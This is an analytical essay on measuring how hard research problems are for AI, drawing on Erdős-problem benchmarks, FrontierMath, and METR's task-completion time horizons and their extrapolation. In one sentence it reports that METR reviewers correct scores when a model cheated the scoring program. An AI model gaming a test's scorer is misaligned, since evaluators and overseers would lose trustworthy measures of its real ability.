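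Epoch changed its grading that summer too. It dropped two problems because their checking programs would have missed correct solutions. In August it credited people with a result in group theory because one of them said nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for results where AI was instrumental but did not work alone. These changes were sensible, but any of them could change a score, so an estimator should write the rules for accepting and crediting solutions at the same time as the ratings.

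Even the news that a solution exists makes a problem easier, so a model that succeeds after an announcement has solved an easier problem than the one the raters rated. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by its model Astra, including a proof that nonsofic groups, a long-sought kind of algebraic object, exist. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. Such news also affects how hard people try. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

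### Signs that a problem is hard

People most often judge a problem's difficulty by how many years it has been open, which is probably the least reliable sign. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left well over a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website where companies and hobbyists look for targets for their AI systems. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 more or less by itself. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into this, and The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises his reasons. Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones, so their age is weak evidence that they are hard.

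Some of the problems already had published answers. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a language model had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Google's Gemini found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

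Counting serious attempts is better than counting the years a problem has been open, because it measures the work done. But the count exaggerates difficulty if everyone tried the same thing, because ten failures that share a first step are mostly evidence about that step. Problem 1196 is about collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Nature cites several commenters who said that people working on it had always begun by restating it in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro kept the original wording and found a solution in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

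Experts can also rate problems directly. Erdős did this by offering prizes, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Prizes make good ratings because they are dated and cost the rater money if somebody solves the problem. But a single number combines a problem's importance with its difficulty, so an estimator should ask experts to rate each separately. Experts also can't know everything about a problem in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that only an analysis of the solutions will show which problems needed new theory, and that even the most impressive AI results up to July 2026 applied known techniques.

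The last sign is a known barrier, an argument that some approach can't work. Complexity theorists have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle whether P equals NP, a central question about what computers can solve quickly. Another kind of barrier is a proof that solving the problem would also settle a famous open one. Barriers are the most informative sign because they concern the problem itself, whereas the other signs partly reflect how much attention it has received. But barriers only cover methods that somebody has analysed, and few problems outside mathematics have known barriers.

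Early success rates were consistent with Tao's warning. In January he estimated that AI tools could solve one or two percent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) describes a database of attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that showed the same success rate, with most successes on easier problems. Google DeepMind's system then tried 353 problem statements already translated into formal logic and resolved nine. Those nine statements come from seven problems, only four of which the system unambiguously resolved. A success rate also means little unless someone chose the problems for their difficulty beforehand.

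### FrontierMath Erdős

In August 2026 Bloom chose the problems that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open on his website. He included a problem only if a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 68 conjectures. Bloom had earlier criticised people for treating his whole website as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

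To score, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program confirms that the model proved exactly the stated conjecture and assumed nothing extra. The model works without human help or internet access, but it has mathematical software and copies of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

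GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved problem 126, which asks how many different prime numbers must appear if you take n whole numbers, add every pair and factorise the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the count is at least a constant times log n, and Astra raised this lower bound to a constant times √n. Astra also solved problem 74, about networks that are almost two-colourable, by disproving what Erdős and his co-authors had suspected.

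Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the disproof cost $405, more than the $300 limit they had put in writing beforehand. The run went over the limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and the software metered its spending at about half the true rate.

If the 68 conjectures are treated as a sample of similar problems, the 95% interval for Astra's success rate runs from roughly 0.4% to 10%. For a model that solved none, it runs from 0% to about 5%, so one run barely separates Astra from the others. Epoch's further attempts with Astra, which used larger budgets and varied setups, are more informative. Across all attempts it solved five of the conjectures:

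| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. It can solve a couple of the problems reliably, a few more with luck, and most of them rarely or never, so its 3% score doesn't mean that it has a 3% chance on each one. Epoch tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. Astra may still be able to solve some of these, since it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time on a problem that it solves one time in three.

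The Lean requirement makes the scores hard to dispute but probably too low. A model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard theorems not yet in Lean's library.

### What the failures cost

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost of all attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. The 14 successful attempts account for $4,566 of that, or 2%. They cost between $47 and $1,384 each, with an average of about $330. Anyone who saw only the transcripts of those attempts would underestimate the cost of solving such a problem by a factor of more than 130.

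This error is called selection on success, inferring difficulty from reported successes without counting failed attempts. It is common because few people publish failures. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous Erdős problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which could mean ten problems or a thousand. Epoch itself stopped displaying failed attempts on its open-problems website in June 2026.

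Including failed attempts gives the average cost of a solution, but a forecaster also needs to know the cost of the next one. A run at the official budget cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, or $10,000 each. The rest of Epoch's spending solved three more, at over $60,000 each. Some of that money went to solving the same problems again, so the true cost of a new solution was lower, but costs tend to rise once a model has solved the problems that are easy for it.

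OpenAI tested an unreleased model on a much larger set of problems and released 722 of its manuscripts on 6 October. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, and the model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group counts as one success, the success rate is about 9%. This figure is rough because some groups report progress without a full solution, and it depends heavily on how OpenAI chose the problems.

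OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Like Epoch's $330, this average leaves out the failures. If the failures also took three hours each, the total would be about 32 hours per result (4,000 × 3 ÷ 372), and they may well have taken longer, as nearly all of Epoch's did.

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that the October result closest to the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published Lean versions of many of the proofs, and that by late October it had withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. The newsletter also quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if a problem was "open".

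Checking a proof doesn't verify how the model found it. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who would treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Someone estimating difficulty can rely on the theorems that Lean has checked and still be unsure how hard they were for the model.

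Bloom's August list is a useful test because he picked the problems for their difficulty without knowing what the October model could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, or a quarter, by 29 October, about two months later. Astra solved five of these for Epoch, and OpenAI's release supplied many of the others. The 25% isn't a benchmark score, since the outside solvers had no fixed budget and could try as often as they liked. Epoch keeps their solutions separate from the models' official scores.

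### The unit distance problem

Before May 2026, experts had good reason to think a result like this was further away. In February, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* judged that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that parts of the internet had vastly overhyped every individual result so far. His remark was fair about the results he had seen, but the problem OpenAI's model solved three months later was of a different kind.

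The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof and raised this to $500 in 1995, according to The Washington Post. Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem and generally believed the conjecture. OpenAI's model disproved it with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

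Mathematicians who commented on the proof were very impressed. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and Jacob Tsimerman called the construction intimidating. OpenAI published their comments in a paper released with the result, and Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining the company. But Bloom also calls the result a watershed, and it soon helped people solve other problems.

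Anthropic employees then said that their Claude Mythos model could also solve the problem, with what one of them called a "cute, simple proof". The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* adds that Litt thought the Mythos result a bit worse than OpenAI's. The problem may have been much easier by then, because everyone knew that the conjecture was false. For decades, people who trusted the general opinion had been trying to prove it. A simple proof at that point therefore doesn't show that the problem was easy from the start.

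Proof length is no better as a measure. OpenAI's version was 18 pages, while a later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines, or about 67,000 lines per page. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but the Lean version had to prove from first principles. If the unit distance problem had been in FrontierMath Erdős, a model with a $300 budget would probably have scored zero on it, even with the right idea.

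### Why experts misjudged FrontierMath Tier 4

The original FrontierMath tests a different kind of rating, because the people who wrote its problems know the answers but chose problems that would be hard for machines. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of new problems by expert mathematicians. In July 2025, Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). The best model at launch scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of the 48 private problems (13%) in one run and 8 over two runs.

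In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Saturation took about 14 months.

Part of the rise came from correcting errors in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems, so the first and last scores are not from the same test. But even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to score on, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the remaining problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Access could have helped with those 28, but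 a score near 98% also requires solving nearly all the problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

Estimates from the models' own results went out of date just as quickly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined 32 runs of GPT-5 with runs of other models, and concluded that even with more runs, these models together would probably solve less than 70% of the problems. Epoch also gave GPT-5 about a hundred more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it still solved none. Repeated attempts measure the limits of one generation of models, so they couldn't help anyone predict how soon a new model would succeed.

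The experts may have been right that the problems take people weeks. If they made a mistake, it was to expect problems that are very hard for people to stay hard for machines for a long time. FrontierMath problems also have definite answers that a program can check, and the people who wrote them could already solve them, so no model had to decide what was worth asking. An expert's rating may still put problems in roughly the right order. To turn that order into a forecast, an estimator needs to see how far down the list each new model gets, and to ask the experts how likely a model is to solve each problem by a given date, instead of accepting descriptions such as "exceptionally difficult".

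### A protocol for laboratory science

Laboratory sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so the people running a test have to specify much more in advance. A team that wants to rate forty open problems in chemistry, for example, should first turn each one into a result that somebody could measure. "Find a better way to join these two building blocks" is too vague to measure, so the team could change it to "join them in one vessel, with a yield of at least 50% for eight of these ten pairs." They should then search the literature for existing solutions and have a second person repeat the search.

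Five chemists from different groups rate each problem independently, before they discuss it or see any AI output. They record how many person-years have already gone into it, which approaches failed and why, any known barriers, and how much work they expect a skilled group to need. They rate its significance on a separate scale. Each chemist also gives a probability that a named system will succeed by a certain date, with a fixed budget for computing, materials and robot time. The team publishes the ratings, or deposits them with someone outside the project, before the first experiment.

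Some of the forty should be problems that a laboratory has solved but not published. The First Proof project uses such problems in mathematics, which guarantees that they are solvable and of known difficulty. Contributors need to search their own files first, because in the first round the Fields medallist Martin Hairer overlooked a partial proof on an archived copy of his website, and people found it online. If a system fails on most of these solved problems, its failures on the open ones don't show that they are especially hard.

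Referees should judge each claim without knowing which system or person produced it. In First Proof's second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions this way, with two or three referees for each. They also judged novelty and the accuracy of citations, and they could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. For 7 of the 10 problems, at least one AI system's submission passed review. Refereeing is slow and somewhat subjective, and in chemistry it isn't enough, because a referee can't tell from a manuscript whether a reaction works.

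At least two other laboratories therefore have to repeat each experiment. Suppose the system claims to have solved all forty problems but has solved only four, and a laboratory confirms 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. One laboratory would confirm 3.6 true claims and 1.8 false ones on average, so a third of the confirmed claims would be false. If two laboratories have to confirm each claim, and their errors are independent, about 3.2 true claims and 0.1 false ones would pass on average.

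Finally, the team publishes the result and cost of every attempt, including those cut short by broken equipment, along with a log of any human help. If a chemist works out why 384 reactions failed, as in the October project, the log should include that. The team should report success rates separately for problems the raters thought easy and those they thought hard. If a problem looks trivial afterwards, the team can note this but should still count it.

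## Measuring difficulty by the time a skilled human needs

Experts can often say which of two open problems is harder, but rarely by how much. Measuring difficulty by the hours skilled people need puts a one-hour task and a forty-hour task on the same scale, so an estimator can track how long a task AI can complete and how quickly that length is changing. The best-known measurements of this kind are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

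A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, describes one of the longer tasks, which is to write code that matches up payments from different time zones and in different currencies. Experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average.

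METR measures how long tasks take skilled humans by paying professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

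The model then attempts the same tasks, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR now makes six independent runs per task, about a thousand in all. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task for the original study. Reviewers check suspicious runs and correct the score if the model cheated the scoring program.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer:

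p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, h is its 50% horizon, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and e is about 2.718. METR finds the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from ten hours to twenty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than h, because 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39.

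The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 0.41, and the odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43% chance for an eight-hour task.

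### The horizons measured so far

The first five values below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |
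| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one working week |

The last three estimates are much less certain than the others. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and its researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described its task suite as nearly saturated. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

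METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles every 3.6 months. METR's earlier chart had shown a doubling time of four months, and its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found one of seven months for the period since 2019.

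A model's time horizon depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first task suite and about three hours on the next. METR (2026) accepts that changing the pool of tasks also changes, slightly, the quantity it is estimating. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a set of unusual machine-learning problems, gives Opus 4.6 about 38 hours, compared with METR's 12, and GPT-4 about 24 minutes, compared with METR's 4. But its doubling time is 4.8 months, fairly close to METR's.

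Errors in the human times also affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks. If they did, the recorded times would be too short for those tasks in particular, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

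### Extrapolating to a working month and a working year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to a working month would take log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, and going to a working year would take log₂(2,000/16) = 7.0.

| Target | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
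| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, models would reach a one-month horizon between May 2027 and March 2028, and a one-year horizon between July 2028 and April 2030. The faster rate has fitted better so far. At that rate, models would reach a 40-hour horizon by mid-August 2026, and Astra, released in early September, had a horizon of roughly 40 hours. The agreement is only suggestive, since METR measured the two models on different suites and the 16 hours for Mythos Preview was a minimum.

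The extrapolation makes seven assumptions:

- The starting value is right. If the true value was 2.3 times lower, every date would be about five months later at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.
- The doubling time stays constant. It could lengthen if money or computing power runs short, or shorten if AI speeds up its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR found progress at Anthropic running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.
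- Every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there are similar flat or steep stretches between a week and a year.
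- The human times for long tasks are right. In the suite METR released in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the others were estimates.
- A working month is one long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a scientist's month consists of separate jobs like these, so a machine might do most of that month's work before its horizon reaches 167 hours.
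- Succeeding half the time is good enough. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph demanding only 50% success doesn't address reliability. It may be enough if somebody can check the results cheaply, as with a computer-checked proof, but not if each failure uses up a month of laboratory time.
- Horizons in software carry over to science. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter, each target is another 6.6 doublings away, which adds 27 months at the faster rate and 47 at the slower one.

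### Whether the risk of failure is constant

The assumption about reliability would matter less if there were a simple rule for converting a 50% horizon into any other. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its chance of success then halves with each additional h of work:

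p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is the t that makes p equal 0.8, which is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, although the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the figure as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model predicts 1 hour 33 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's paper, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model implies about a third.

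Since 16 hours is a lower bound on Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, the gap is probably larger than it looks. If the true 50% horizon is 24 hours, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 8 hours, even further from the measured 3. The measured value would match the prediction only if the 50% horizon were about 9.6 hours, or 12.4 hours using Naam's figure. Both horizons are noisy, so the ratio for one AI model is weak evidence, but these measurements all differ from the predictions in the same direction.

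A likely reason is that tasks that take people the same amount of time aren't equally hard for a machine. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the risk of failure, its success rate would have been similar on all of them.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the observed ratio even if Ord is right about each kind separately. Suppose a model has a half-life of 4 hours on half the tasks and 64 hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is 12.1 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.7 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The model fails some fairly short tasks because they belong to the harder kind, so an estimator who knows a task's kind can predict success much better than one who knows only its length.

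The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% point. With a horizon of 16 hours, Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about 14 minutes, while METR's curve, fitted to Mythos Preview's two values, puts it at about 4 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. On long tasks, METR's curve gives the higher chance of success. For work that takes a person 64 hours, it gives about 24%, while Ord's model gives 6%. That difference matters to a laboratory that can make many attempts and recognise a good result.

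### Whether human time measures scientific difficulty

METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few are unforgiving of mistakes. A chemist who wastes the last of a reagent can't start again the way a programmer usually can.

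METR agrees that the difference is real and has tried to measure it. Its original paper found much lower success on messier tasks, but no sign that progress on them was slower or had levelled off. METR later found that success is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. These findings support the growth rate but not the length of the horizon. If messiness shortens the horizon tenfold, reaching a given target takes 3.3 more doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate.

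The November update gives a reason to doubt even the growth rate for some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, describes two new tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR can't fit a curve to a task on which every model scores zero, so the chart doesn't show whether progress on such tasks is close or far away.

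A more basic objection is that tasks that take the same amount of time can be difficult in different ways. Marcus thinks that rating a problem by how long a person takes was a flawed premise from the start. The payment task takes a person about three working days, mainly because it has a 3,000-word specification full of special cases. A mathematician might spend the same three days looking for one idea, then write the proof in twenty minutes. A system that writes code quickly and rarely loses track of details has most of what it needs for the payment task but may still be unable to find the proof.

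METR partly addresses this by requiring each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split up. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The requirement rules out a year-long task made of two thousand unrelated, easy one-hour tasks, but a year of debugging would still get the same rating as a year spent looking for one idea.

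Researchers spend much of their recorded time searching for ideas that work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, and contributors said that most of that time went into ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

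METR's rough conversion puts those last two gains at 16 and 24 hours of human work. The contest suits the models because it has an exact measure of success, and they can test one small idea after another against it. They may not be able to do other tasks that take a person 24 hours. The speedrun's maintainer thought that roughly 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be added to the project, but many weren't very original.

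Averaging only the successful attempts also selects on success, which matters most when success is rare. Suppose ten scientists each work on a problem for up to a year. One solves it after three months, and the other nine work the full year without solving it. Under METR's rule, the recorded time would be three months, or 500 hours. The total effort was 9.25 person-years, or 18,500 hours, which is 37 times as much. The effect is much smaller on METR's software tasks, because most people succeed. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

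Many of the most important problems have no recorded human solving time. Nobody had previously solved the open Erdős problems that Astra solved in the FrontierMath Erdős tests, so nobody knows how many hours each would have taken a skilled mathematician. Mathematicians could guess, but their guesses could be as wrong as Hilbert's ranking, and timing new people after the solution is public would underestimate the time needed.

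### Comparing time horizons with real research

If horizons mainly measure execution, agents with long horizons should be able to do the engineering in a research project but may fail to produce a good result. Kirgis and colleagues found this pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, ended similarly.

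Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. A system that satisfied the authors half the time would fail to satisfy them both times in a quarter of such trials. The authors also knew their own findings, which made them well informed but may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Still, the study tests whether an expert considers the result good, which METR's main tasks do not.

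OpenAI has far more cases, all from its own research. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A success that needed intervention is weaker than one on METR's suite, where the model works alone.

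OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up report, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If we place each group of tasks at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through the two points, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, close to the benchmark's pace, but the October horizon is roughly an eighteenth of a working week. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. METR says its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but they may differ on OpenAI's own work. However, the 80% values depend on extending a curve through two points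 to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups, so they could easily be wrong.

Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data. He had read OpenAI's September chart as showing little or no improvement on real research tasks. From the November data, he estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons he derives from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted.

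Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that specialists might be up to ten times faster. If researchers at OpenAI and Google estimate how long a task would take themselves, a tenfold difference would leave a gap of only three or four times. Growth may also look slower than it is. OpenAI warned that employees may have changed the tasks they give to agents as the models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they moved on to harder tasks, the success rate would understate the progress. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger for short horizons in real work than for slow growth in those horizons.

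The kind of work affected success at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The researchers OpenAI asked said that people still supplied most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of these researchers thought they were still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

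## Estimating how many ideas are still missing

Anyone who extends the trend in time horizons assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. Some of the recent improvement came from new ideas about how to build AI, and OpenAI's researchers say that people still supply most of these ideas. If automating research requires AI concepts that nobody has thought of yet, a forecaster needs to know how many are missing and how fast such ideas arrive. Nobody can observe the number missing. People have tried four ways of guessing it or working around it, and their results range from a few decades to many centuries.

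The number of missing ideas also depends on what one wants to automate. The system that found the October reaction carried out most of a chemistry project with existing methods, so for that kind of work the number may be close to zero. Most of the estimates below concern a much broader goal, usually called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is software that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. They are better guides to automating a whole field than one project.

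### Asking researchers how far they have come

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher until 1993, estimates progress by asking experts. After a conference in 2012, he guessed that in the areas he knew best, AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, and colleagues with equally long careers roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked other specialists he met for similar estimates for their own subfields. He told them to consider their subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because people can always redefine a field around whatever it turned out to do well.

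If a fraction f of the distance took twenty years, the rest will take 20/f − 20 years at the same pace. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the answers, including these:

| Expert | Subfield | Year | Distance in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
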